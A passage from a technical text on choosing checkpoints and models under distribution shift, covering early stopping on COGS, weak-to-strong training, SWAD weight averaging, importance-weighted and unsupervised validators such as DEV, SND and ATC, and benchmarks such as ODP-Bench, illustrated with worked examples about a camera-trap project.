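With a patience of 2, the run ends after 2,500 updates and the team keeps the checkpoint from 1,500. At site A, target accuracy is still rising at that point, perhaps because the network is still learning what the animals look like after it has learned enough to classify the familiar pictures. The chosen checkpoint scores 52%, the last saved one scores 63%, and a longer run would have reached 69%. Regret is measured only against candidates in the pool, so it would include only 11 of the 17 points lost by stopping early.

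At site B, the target curve peaks before the validation curve. After 1,000 updates, the network starts to rely on the old cameras' backgrounds, which keeps raising validation accuracy but lowers target accuracy. Early stopping loses 3 points, and training for all 3,500 updates would lose 14. The team can't tell from the validation column which of the two sites it is dealing with.

### COGS and the cost of stopping early

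The language benchmark COGS, in which a model translates English sentences such as "The puppy slept" into logical formulas, is a real case of site A. Its validation sentences come from the same distribution as the training sentences, but its test sentences, called the generalization split, differ systematically. Kim and Linzen, who created COGS, reported a test accuracy of 35% for a Transformer, the standard type of network for language. They checked the model every 500 updates with a patience of 5, so a run ended 2,500 updates after its last improvement.

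In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) switched off early stopping in the original code and changed nothing else, and accuracy on the generalization split rose to 65%. They then trained their own models for a fixed 50,000 updates, rescaled the vectors that represent words and positions, kept the learning rate constant and dropped label smoothing, a technique that makes a network's predictions less confident. These changes raised accuracy to 81%.

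Csordás and colleagues tried three ways of scaling the vectors. The models all finished at 100% accuracy on the validation sentences, but they scored 62%, 78% and 80% on the generalization split. In some cases, early stopping would have picked a checkpoint with less than half of the run's final generalization accuracy. The original setup was also very sensitive to the random seed, and changing it from 1 to 2 in the official code lowered the accuracy to 2.5%.

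Csordás and colleagues found this by looking at the generalization split, and they say they saw no other way. The 81% is therefore partly an oracle result. All three scaling schemes had perfect validation accuracy, so only test accuracy could separate them, and the paper reports the best one. The rise from 35% to 65% is less affected, because it came from a single change that any developer could make without labels from the generalization split. But without those labels, a developer would have had no reason to expect the change to help.

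Longer training also helped on PCFG, a benchmark of list operations. Csordás and colleagues trained for about 237 epochs instead of the 25 in earlier work. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% on sequences longer than those in training, and from 72% to 87% on new combinations of familiar operations.

### When loss and accuracy disagree

Many developers monitor the validation loss instead of accuracy. For a classifier this is usually the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer. This loss can rise while accuracy improves. Suppose a checkpoint is right on 60 of 100 examples, with $p=0.6$ on each of those and $p=0.3$ on the others. Its loss is 0.79. A later checkpoint is right on 70, with $p=0.99$ on each, but it is so confident in its 30 mistakes that $p=0.001$ on them, which raises the loss to 2.08.

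Csordás and colleagues found that loss and accuracy on the generalization split both rose during training on COGS and on CFQ, a benchmark of database queries. The loss rose because it grew more on the wrong answers than it shrank on the right ones. On PCFG, the test loss fell, rose and fell again while accuracy only went up. Even with validation data from the target distribution, a developer who monitors the loss could therefore stop at the wrong time, and Csordás and colleagues recommend using accuracy instead.

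The gap can be wider for language models that act as agents, because the loss measures something quite different from success. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent reads descriptions of rooms and types commands to complete a chore. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a scripted expert's solutions to three kinds of chores, including cleaning an object and putting it away. Training ran for up to 50 epochs, and the paper tested checkpoints on new chores of the same kinds and on three kinds left out of training, such as heating or cooling an object before putting it away.

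The validation loss, which measures how well the model predicts the expert's commands, reached its minimum within the first few epochs and then rose steadily. But the agent's success rate could keep improving much later in the run, on both familiar and new kinds of chores. Ferraz and colleagues found the same pattern in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science tasks. In several settings, success on unfamiliar tasks was highest near the end of the 50 epochs.

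This also happened on familiar kinds of chores, so domain shift can't be the whole explanation. The loss penalizes an agent for each command that differs from the expert's, even when the agent's commands would finish the chore. The curves are also noisy. Success sometimes dropped sharply from one checkpoint to another, and with only 61 test chores of the unfamiliar kinds, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of about 6 points.

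A developer can remove the mismatch between loss and success without target data by running the agent on new chores of the familiar kinds and selecting the checkpoint by success rate. This takes more computation, and the success rate may saturate. In Ferraz and colleagues' main experiments, a fine-tuned Ministral 3-8B succeeded on 98.6% of familiar chores after ten epochs, but on only 34.4% of unfamiliar ones. When success on familiar chores is that close to 100%, it leaves almost no room to tell later checkpoints apart.

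### When the target peaks first

Training methods that give rare groups more weight often show the same pattern as site B. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy peaked early and then declined under class reweighting, group reweighting and GroupDRO, but was more stable under group subsampling. On Waterbirds, where runs lasted 360 epochs, the best checkpoint came after an average of 3 epochs for group reweighting, 6 for GroupDRO and 257 for ERM.

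Reweighting trains the network on the same few pictures repeatedly. If each of the four Waterbirds groups supplies a quarter of the draws, then after three epochs the network has trained on each of the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land about 64 times on average, but has not yet trained on roughly a third of the 3,498 pictures of landbirds on land. At this stage reweighting resembles subsampling, as Youbi Idrissi and colleagues point out. With more training, the network can memorize the 56 pictures and go back to using the background for everything else. Theory gives a stronger result for linear classifiers that can separate the classes, showing that long training without regularization leads to the same classifier whatever the weights.

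These early peaks came from validation with group labels. A developer who selects checkpoints by overall validation accuracy can miss them.

Wrong training labels can produce an early peak too. In the experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers trained a strong language model on labels from a weaker one and tested it against the true labels. The shift here is in the labels, since a validation set labelled by the weak model contains the same kinds of errors as the training set. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered,

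$$\text{PGR}=\frac{A_{\text{student}}-A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{weak}}},$$

where $A_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the accuracy of the strong model when it trains on true labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student at 70% has a PGR of 50%.

When the two models were similar in size, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training. When the gap was large, it often rose and then fell well before the end of a single epoch. The student had not seen any example twice, so it was learning the weak model's systematic errors rather than memorizing individual examples. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked typically raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points. On standard language tasks, it raised the PGR by 15 points over the end of training and by 10 over stopping on the weak labels,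 so stopping on the weak labels captured only about a third of the possible gain.

The researchers call stopping on the true labels cheating and use it only to estimate how much a better stopping rule could gain. They note that the best accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluation is noisy. They also added a loss term to the training that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they disagree with the weak labels. When the gap between the models was large, this reduced the advantage of true-label stopping over weak-label stopping from 15 points to about 5.

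Later work mostly agrees that overfitting to weak labels is a danger, but not on whether stopping early is necessary. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds that imply the strong model should avoid training too long on weak labels. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) also finds significant overfitting, but addresses it by improving the labels and questions rather than changing the stopping time. This allowed some models to recover the whole performance gap on mathematics problems. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows theoretically that a student can surpass its teacher by stopping early when data are plentiful. It also finds that early stopping isn't strictly required with a finite training set. An earlier analysis did require it, but assumed training on the whole distribution of weak labels.

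Memorizing the training set does not always lower target accuracy. In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) compared five optimizers and trained over 20,000 models. On Colored MNIST, where colour predicts the label in training but mostly suggests the wrong label on the target, plain gradient descent and its close variants learned to rely on colour. Adam and RMSProp, which adapt the step size for each weight, instead seemed to memorize the training set and reached 100% accuracy on it. To reach 100%, a network must predict the correct label even for training images whose colour suggests the wrong one. Naganuma and colleagues conclude that memorization happened to help on the target.

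The ten RMSProp models with the best target accuracy averaged 52.8% and the ten best Adam models 52.4%, compared with 14.6% for plain gradient descent. This improvement only brought them to about the level of guessing between two classes. One RMSProp model reached 89.3%, but a classifier that relies on the digits' shape can reach only about 75% on the target domain, so this model had probably learned to associate the colours with the labels in reverse and would have failed on the training domains. Training-domain validation selected models with about 10% target accuracy for all five optimizers.

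### Training for a fixed number of updates

The simplest alternative to early stopping is to set the length of training in advance. Csordás and colleagues trained for 50,000 updates on COGS. A fixed length prevents a saturated validation score from ending the run, but the developer still needs a basis for choosing the number of updates.

A standard number of training updates may be wrong for a particular dataset. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) found that the usual 5,000 were too few for training on DomainNet to converge. ERM re-evaluated with 15,000 updates had an average target accuracy of 44.0%, compared with the published 40.9%. A developer could notice this problem without target data, because the model would still be improving on the training domains. But convergence on those domains doesn't show whether target accuracy has already peaked.

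Ferraz and colleagues also chose fixed budgets, 10 epochs for ALFWorld and 30 for ScienceWorld, after seeing that the validation loss was misleading. They describe these budgets as a compromise between performance, cost and reliability across setups, and suggest even longer runs for anyone who mainly cares about unfamiliar tasks. The threefold difference between two similar benchmarks shows that a budget from one setting is a poor guide to another. Their curves also measured success on the unfamiliar tasks, so target results probably influenced the budgets, although the curves came from a different language model than the main results. A fixed budget doesn't use target data during the run, but it assumes that the new target will respond to training time like the ones the developer used to set the budget.

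### Averaging over a stretch of training

If the best moment is uncertain, a developer can combine many moments. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights of several checkpoints, usually fewer than ten, from a preset point to the end of training. The result is a single network, no slower to use than any of the checkpoints. Cha and colleagues proposed SWAD, a version that averages the weights $\theta_t$ after every update in a window from $t_s$ to $t_e$:

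$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t.$$

They chose the window using the loss $L$ on held-out data from the training domains. The window starts at the first point $t_s$ where the loss is no higher than at any of the next $N_s-1$ checks. It ends at the first point from which the loss stays above $r\,L(t_s)$ for $N_e$ checks in a row. They used $N_s=3$, $N_e=6$ and $r=1.3$, except on VLCS, where they used $r=1.2$.

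Suppose the validation loss at successive checks is 0.60, 0.45, 0.40, 0.42, 0.41, 0.44, 0.50, 0.53, 0.55, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58 and 0.60. The window starts at the third check because neither of the next two losses is below 0.40. With $r=1.3$, the threshold is 0.52. The loss stays above it for six checks starting at the eighth, so the window ends there. Early stopping would have kept only the model from the third check.

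Cha and colleagues argue that averaging finds flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. If a new domain shifts the loss surface slightly, the loss should rise less for a model in the middle of a flat region than for one at its edge. They found that ordinary training ends up at the edge. They also prove a bound on the target loss that favours flat regions. However, like the Ben-David bound, it contains a divergence between the domains that is the same for every model and may be large. It also assumes that the same labelling rule holds in every domain.

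They also tested how much the choice of window matters. The table shows target accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Weights averaged | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100th update from 4,000 to 5,000 | 86.5 | 76.7 |
| Every update from 4,000 to 5,000 | 86.6 | 76.9 |
| Every 100th update in SWAD's window | 86.5 | 78.0 |
| Every update from SWAD's start to 5,000 | 87.1 | 77.6 |
| Every update in the window with the best validation accuracy | 86.2 | 78.6 |
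| Every update in SWAD's window | 87.1 | 78.9 |

Averaging weights over SWAD's window gave accuracy 0.5 points higher on PACS and 2.0 points higher on VLCS than averaging over the last 1,000 updates. Choosing the end of the window made no difference on PACS but added 1.3 points on VLCS. The window whose averaged model had the best validation accuracy did worse than SWAD's on both datasets, which Cha and colleagues attribute to overfitting the validation set. Several of these differences are no larger than the reported spread between runs, which is up to 0.7 points.

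SWAD still involves some model selection, although Cha and colleagues describe it as free of model selection. The validation loss sets both ends of the window, and they tuned $N_s$, $N_e$ and $r$ on the validation sets. SWAD does make the result depend less on any single checkpoint, which is useful because they found that accuracy fluctuated a lot from check to check during ordinary training on PACS.

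SWAD still assumes that the periods of low validation loss and good target accuracy overlap. At site A, its window could close long before target accuracy peaks. If every checkpoint in the window relies on the old cameras' backgrounds, their average probably will too. SWAD is also harder to use when validation loss is close to zero, as on a saturated benchmark, because random fluctuations can then easily push the loss above a threshold of 1.3 times the starting value.

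### Stopping when activations diverge

Activation-based early stopping uses the network's internal activations to decide when to stop training. *Improving Meta-Learning Generalization with Activation-Based Early-Stopping* (Guiroy, Pal and colleagues, 2022) developed it for meta-learning, which trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. The new tasks may come from a different image dataset than the training tasks, so performance on validation tasks can peak at a different point in training than performance on the new tasks.

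The method needs a few unlabelled inputs from one target task, for example five images. The developer passes these through the network at each checkpoint and records four statistics of the activations (the outputs of the network's units) in every layer. The statistics summarize the average activations, their squares, the average squared activations and the products of different units' activations. The developer does the same with inputs from the validation tasks and looks for a stretch of training in which the two series move in opposite directions. For a statistic with values $\psi_T$ on target inputs and $\psi_V$ on validation inputs, the divergence between times $t_1$ and $t_2$ is

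$$d=-\rho(\psi_T,\psi_V)\,(t_2-t_1),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two series over that period. The method finds the layer, statistic and starting time with the largest $d$, and keeps the checkpoint at which that divergence begins. Guiroy and colleagues' explanation is that further training beyond that point specializes the network in the training tasks.

On average, the method closed 47.8% of the gap between the accuracy from validation-based stopping and the best accuracy in the run. When validation-based stopping reached less than 95% of the best accuracy, the method closed 69.2% of the gap, and in the other cases it closed 14.5%. For example, if validation-based stopping gives 40% accuracy and the best checkpoint gives 50%, closing 69.2% of the gap would give about 47%.

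This is a large gain for five unlabelled images, but the method doesn't help when nobody has sampled the target. Guiroy and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car trained on North American road signs and sent to another country, where it has collected pictures that nobody has labelled yet. The camera team would likewise have to install the fourth camera before using the method. The method also searches only up to the peak in validation accuracy, so it could help at site B, but at site A or on COGS it could only stop training even earlier.

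### A validation split for generalization

Csordás and colleagues propose that future benchmarks include separate validation and test sets for the generalization split, in addition to the usual ones. Researchers could then choose checkpoints using examples that differ systematically from the training data, without touching the test set. The test set could be harder than this validation set, to help detect overfitting to the latter. This is easy to arrange when the task is to handle longer sequences. For example, if the training sentences have up to 20 words, the validation sentences could have 21 to 30 and the test sentences more than 30. For other kinds of generalization, they suggest developing models on some datasets and testing them on others that pose the same problem.

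CFQ already has a validation set of this kind, but its creators argue that researchers should tune hyperparameters only on data from the training distribution. Tuning on that data tests whether a method generalizes when the developer knows nothing about the shift, while tuning on a generalization split tests what the method can do when the developer knows the type of shift in advance.

Such a split is close to the reserved domain discussed earlier and also assumes that the shift in validation resembles the one in deployment. Performance on longer sentences is a good predictor of performance on still longer ones, but may be a poor predictor of performance on unfamiliar grammar. Even a similar type of shift may not help. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, validation on unfamiliar combinations of attributes did no better than validation on familiar ones.

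## Ranking models without target labels

A validator is a score that a developer can compute without target labels for every candidate, then use to pick the best one. Some validators use only data from the training domains, so the camera team could apply them before installing the fourth camera. Training-domain validation, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation and the inferred groups described earlier all work this way.

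Other validators also need unlabelled inputs from the target domain, so they can't be used in the strict setting, where nobody has sampled the target. As with activation-based early stopping, the team would have to install the fourth camera before choosing a model. Researchers designed most of these validators for unsupervised domain adaptation.

### A penalty for differences between training domains

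Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, proposed a validator that stays within the strict setting. It adds a penalty to the validation loss if a candidate's features differ between the training domains:

$$V(c)=(1-\alpha)\,L(c)+\alpha\,D(c).$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy on held-out training-domain data, and $D$ is the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two distributions of feature vectors are. Lyu and colleagues selected the candidate with the lowest $V$. They set $\alpha=0.2$ by hand and, for each hyperparameter combination, considered only checkpoints between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss.

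They justify the penalty with a theorem that the smallest possible difference between the training and target domains' features cannot increase as the tolerated classification loss rises. This is to be expected, because tolerating a higher loss only adds models to choose from. The theorem would also hold if the minimum never changed, so it does not establish a trade-off. It also concerns the difference from the target domain, which the score cannot measure.

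Lyu and colleagues tested the rule on twelve specialised methods, without ERM. The table averages their results over the twelve.

| Dataset | Accuracy with training-domain validation | Accuracy with the penalty | Methods that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.4 | 84.0 | 7 of 12 |
| VLCS | 78.0 | 78.5 | 8 of 12 |
| Colored MNIST, 10% domain | 10.2 | 11.4 | 9 of 12 |

On PACS, most methods improved slightly, but three lost between 2.6 and 4.4 points. On Colored MNIST, the best result was 15.6%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. The penalty can hardly detect the colour shortcut there, because features that encode only colour have almost the same distribution in every domain. Each colour appears in about half of every domain's images, and only the link between colour and label changes. The small gains may even come from the percentile limits, which exclude the checkpoints with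 the lowest loss.

### Reweighting the validation examples

Importance-weighted validation uses unlabelled target inputs to correct the validation error. It gives more weight to validation examples that resemble the target inputs. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of inputs in the training and target domains, and let $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$. The method assumes covariate shift, which means that the inputs change but the probability $P(y\mid x)$ of each label given the input does not. The target loss of a model $f$ is then

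$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell]=\int q(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,dx=\int p(x)\,w(x)\sum_y P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_p[w\,\ell].$$

The last expression involves only the training distribution, so we can estimate it from labelled validation examples. The derivation also requires that $p(x)>0$ wherever $q(x)>0$, because reweighting cannot account for inputs that never occur in the training domains.

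Suppose 10% of the pictures from the old cameras and 60% of those from the new one show animals at night. Night pictures then get a weight of $0.6/0.1=6$ and day pictures $0.4/0.9=0.44$.

| Candidate | Accuracy by day | Accuracy at night | Ordinary validation | Weighted validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 50 | 90.5 | 68 |
| B | 85 | 80 | 84.5 | 82 |

Ordinary validation picks A, but the weighted score picks B, which is the better model at the new site as long as neither day nor night pictures otherwise differ between cameras.

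The estimate becomes very noisy when the weights are large. For a candidate that is wrong on 10% of day pictures and 30% of night pictures, the target error is 22%. The standard error would be 1.3 points with 1,000 labelled target pictures, but it is 3.2 points with 1,000 weighted pictures from the old cameras. If only 1% of the old pictures show animals at night, the weight of a night picture rises to 60 and the standard error to 10.4 points. The estimate then depends on about ten night pictures, and each mistake on them adds 6 points to the estimated error. In general, for a loss between 0 and 1, the variance of one weighted loss can be as large as $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$ minus the squared target loss, and $\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]$ has no upper limit.

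You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, tried to reduce this variance with deep embedded validation (DEV). It computes the weights from each candidate's features $z$ instead of the raw inputs, because adaptation methods train a network to make the two domains' features similar. A small classifier learns to tell $n_S$ training examples from $n_T$ target examples, and its output gives the weight

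$$w(z)=\frac{n_S}{n_T}\cdot\frac{P(\text{target}\mid z)}{P(\text{training}\mid z)}.$$

DEV then uses the fact that the weights average 1 under the training distribution. If they happen to average more than 1 in the validation sample, the weighted loss is probably too high as well, and DEV corrects for this. With bars for averages over the validation examples, the score is

$$\overline{w\ell}+\eta\,(\overline{w}-1),\qquad \eta=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}.$$

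With the ideal $\eta$, this multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $w\ell$ and $w$. A correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the variance.

You et al. tested DEV on VisDA, where a model learns from computer-generated images and has to classify real ones. They tuned one adaptation method over five learning rates and five values of another setting. The selected model's accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary validation, 54.7% with importance weighting based on features from a pretrained network, and 72.4% with DEV, compared with 72.6% for the oracle. Importance weighting did much worse than ordinary validation, which uses no weights. They attribute this to unstable weights caused by the large gap between the domains.

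Later studies found DEV further from the oracle. One weakness is that DEV needs covariate shift to hold for the features. If adaptation makes the two domains' features indistinguishable, every weight is 1 and DEV reduces to ordinary validation, even if the network has mapped the new site's coyotes onto the features of deer. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* points out that the correction can also fail in practice, because $\eta$ can become enormous when the weights barely vary. It proposes a variant, DEVN, that first divides the weights by their maximum.

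### Confidence, agreement and clusters

Many validators ignore the training labels and look only at a candidate's predictions on the target inputs. The simplest is the average entropy of the predicted probabilities,

$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}H(p_j),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

where $p_j$ contains the class probabilities for target input $j$. Low entropy means confident predictions. A model can achieve it by confidently giving every picture the same label, so information maximization subtracts the average entropy from the entropy of the average prediction, $H(\bar p)$. The score is high when a model is confident about each picture and uses all the classes. Another validator, BNM, rewards the same combination through the sum of the singular values of the matrix of predictions.

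Other validators look at clusters. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, assume that target examples with similar features belong to the same class, so a good model should place each example among many close neighbours. Their score, soft neighbourhood density, takes the vector of class probabilities for each target example and rescales it to length 1. It turns the inner products $S_{ij}$ between these vectors into probabilities and computes the entropy:

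$$P_{ij}=\frac{e^{S_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{S_{ik}/\tau}},\qquad \text{SND}=-\frac1m\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}\ln P_{ij}.$$

With the small constant $\tau=0.05$, distant examples barely affect the score. If 100 pictures form two tight, well-separated clusters of 50, each picture has 49 equally close neighbours and the score is $\ln 49=3.9$. For ten such clusters of ten, it is $\ln 9=2.2$. ClassAMI, which also appears in *Three New Validators*, runs a standard clustering algorithm on the features and measures how well the clusters match the predicted labels.

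A small example shows how a confident but wrong model can rank first. The target set has two pictures of deer followed by two of coyotes. The second column gives each model's probability of "deer".

| Model | Probability of "deer" | Accuracy | Entropy (lower is better) | Information maximization (higher is better) | SND (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 100% | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
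| Collapsed | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| Shortcut | 0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The cautious model is always right, but none of the scores ranks it first. Entropy gives the two confident models the same score, information maximization favours the one that relies on a shortcut such as lighting, and soft neighbourhood density favours the one that labels every picture a deer. Saito and colleagues produced the same entropy failure with small trained networks, where adaptation had aligned target points with the wrong class. They acknowledge that their own score becomes very large if a model gives the same output for every target example, and advise checking that the model does well on the training data. That check wouldn't catch a model that classifies pictures from the old cameras correctly but gives the same output for every picture from the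 new ones.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method of *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), uses labelled training-domain data to calibrate the confidence. For each candidate, it finds a threshold $t$ such that the share of validation examples with confidence of at least $t$ equals the validation accuracy. The estimated target accuracy is the share of target examples above the same threshold:

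$$\hat A_T=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}[s(x_j)\ge t],$$

where $s(x_j)$ is the candidate's confidence on target input $j$. If a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 validation pictures, ATC sets $t$ so that 900 of them lie above it. If only 620 of 1,000 pictures from the new camera do, the estimate is 62%. At the threshold, the wrong predictions above it and the right predictions below it are equally numerous on the validation data. The estimate is accurate only if they also balance on the target, and a shortcut that makes a model confidently wrong upsets that balance.

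Agreement-based methods compare candidates with each other. *ODP-Bench*, a 2025 benchmark by Yu, Li and colleagues, includes one that relies on a pattern called agreement-on-the-line. When many models' accuracies on familiar and target data fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree tend to fall on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to convert each model's validation accuracy into an estimate of its target accuracy.

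### Estimating accuracy and ranking candidates

A validator can estimate accuracy well and still rank candidates badly. Suppose two models have target accuracies of 60% and 63%. Estimates of 62% and 61%, respectively, are each within 2 points of the true value but rank the worse model first. Estimates of 85% and 90% are far too high but rank the models correctly. A correct ranking is enough to choose between the models, but deciding whether either is good enough to deploy requires accurate estimates.

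If the agreement method converts every candidate's validation accuracy with the same rising line, the estimates rank the candidates in the same order as validation accuracy does. The developer would then choose the same model as with training-domain validation, even if every estimate were correct to within a percentage point. Versions that also use each model's own agreement with the others can change the order. Scores such as soft neighbourhood density are not on an accuracy scale, so they can only be used to rank models.

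A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice either, as the invented accuracies for two camera sites showed. *Three New Validators* therefore uses a weighted rank correlation, in which checkpoints with a high score or a high target accuracy count more. Each checkpoint's weight is the square of its relative rank by score or by accuracy, whichever is higher. On one pair of Office-Home domains, entropy had an ordinary rank correlation of 0.85 with target accuracy but a weighted one of 0.25, because checkpoints with accuracies from 40% to 70% all had roughly the same top score.

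### A million checkpoints

In *Three New Validators*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, who had audited adaptation papers in 2021, tested which validators a developer could rely on. For each of 31 pairs of domains, they trained ten adaptation methods with 100 random hyperparameter settings each and saved 20 checkpoints per run. They used two choices of network layer for 19 of the pairs, which brought the total to a million checkpoints. They scored the checkpoints with 35 variants of eight validators.

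Validation accuracy on the training domain had the highest average correlation with target accuracy on two of the four datasets, Office31 and Office-Home, and for six of the ten methods. BNM was best on the other two datasets, DomainNet and a digit dataset. Soft neighbourhood density did worst, although Saito and colleagues had reported that it made near-optimal choices in 80% of their own cases. ClassAMI was best for three methods that train a network to make confident and varied predictions.

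The table shows the validator with the best average correlation for some of the methods, excluding the digits. The last two columns show the target accuracy of the five training runs the validator ranked highest, and how far that accuracy was below the oracle's.

| Method | Best validator | Target accuracy | Points below the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC | ClassAMI | 68.6 | 2.3 |
| BNM (as a training method) | ClassAMI | 66.5 | 2.7 |
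| ATDOC | BNM | 64.5 | 1.7 |
| DANN | validation accuracy | 62.2 | 5.4 |
| GVB | validation accuracy | 61.7 | 6.3 |
| BSP | validation accuracy | 59.8 | 3.3 |

A developer should expect larger losses, because Musgrave and his co-authors used target labels to find the best validator for each method. The loss could cancel the benefit of adapting. On DomainNet, the original, unadapted network had higher validation accuracy than nearly every model DANN produced from it. The models selected this way were no better than the original, which averaged 50.3% target accuracy over the twelve pairs, while the oracle's choices averaged 57.2%.

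MCC with ClassAMI did much better. Its selected models beat the unadapted network on all 30 pairs of photo and drawing domains, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. This is the study's best evidence that a score computed without target labels can be useful. But on the digits, the same combination scored 49.9%, below the unadapted network's 57.6%.

### ODP-Bench

Most earlier work on predicting accuracy without labels used artificially corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy photographs. *ODP-Bench* tested ten methods on 29 datasets with many kinds of shift, using 1,444 trained models. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted scores and target accuracy for the four methods that did best overall. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a model keeps its prediction when the input changes slightly. COTT compares the predicted labels on the target with the true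 labels in the validation data.

| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corrupted images) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| NICO++ | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Office-Home | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| PACS | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| VLCS | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
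| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

The ten methods ranked models well on corrupted images and on some changes of style or background, but none reached a correlation of 0.7 on the two camera-trap datasets, Terra Incognita and iWildCam. The camera team would therefore have little reason to trust these methods, even after collecting pictures from the new site.

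On the last three datasets, the target consists only of the group on which models do worst. For CelebA this is blond men, whom standard models often classify as not blond with high confidence. COTT has a further problem on CelebA because it assumes that predictions will match the class proportions in the validation data, where blond people are a minority. A perfect model would call everyone in the target blond, so the better a model does, the more its predictions depart from those proportions. Having only one class in the target can't explain every failure, though. When Yu, Li and colleagues split PACS by class, four of the five methods they tested still had rank correlations of at least 0.67 in every class, while the fifth never got above 0.51. They conclude that spurious correlations play a key part.

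For each target in the benchmark's domain generalization datasets, the 30 models came from two architectures, three kinds of pretraining and five seeds. Their accuracies probably vary more than those of candidates from one search, which makes them easier to rank. The ten methods also don't include plain validation accuracy, so the table doesn't show whether the unlabelled target data improved the ranking.

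### Selection for a known kind of shift

Validators can do better when the developer knows what kind of shift to expect. Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection Under Prior Probability Shift*, consider an epidemic, in which a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. The class proportions change, while the distribution of inputs within each class does not. A classifier then keeps its true positive rate $r_1$ (the share of sick people it recognizes) and its true negative rate $r_0$ (the share of healthy people it recognizes). If a share $\pi$ of people are sick, its accuracy is

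$$A(\pi)=r_1\,\pi+r_0\,(1-\pi).$$

Suppose classifier A has $r_1=0.60$ and $r_0=0.98$, and classifier B has $r_1=0.90$ and $r_0=0.85$. Before the epidemic, when 5% of people are sick, A is right 96% of the time and B 85%. When 60% are sick, A falls to 75% and B rises to 88%. The unlabelled data reveal $\pi$, because B calls a share $u=r_1\pi+(1-r_0)(1-\pi)$ of people sick. If that share is 60%, then

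$$\pi=\frac{u-(1-r_0)}{r_1-(1-r_0)}=\frac{0.60-0.15}{0.90-0.15}=0.60.$$

The developer can therefore calculate each classifier's accuracy on the new batch and use the best one for that batch. Volpi and colleagues extend this calculation to handle several classes. They tested it on tabular datasets from a public repository, choosing among four kinds of classifier with various settings. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 batches of 100 examples with random class proportions. The models they selected averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for those selected by ordinary validation. The two approaches did about equally well under small shifts, and the advantage of Volpi and colleagues' method grew with the size of the shift.

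The batches were built to satisfy the assumption, so the experiment shows how well the method can do when the developer has identified the shift correctly. Even then, it scored lower than ordinary validation on a wine-quality dataset, 34.9% against 42.3%.

*SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which networks learn to predict the results of simulations of engineering processes, such as rolling hot metal or cooling electronics. The covariate shift assumption holds because the simulator computes the output from the input in the same way everywhere. But the training and target ranges of the main input parameter don't overlap, so the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ that importance weighting needs doesn't exist for the target inputs.

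No selection rule was consistently best across 1,508 training runs. For each of 13 combinations of dataset and network, Setinek and colleagues report the pair of adaptation method and selection rule with the lowest target error. The selection rule in that pair was ordinary validation six times, importance weighting four times and DEV three times. The best pairs came close to the oracle on several tasks, but identifying them required target labels.

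### Choosing among adaptation methods in medicine

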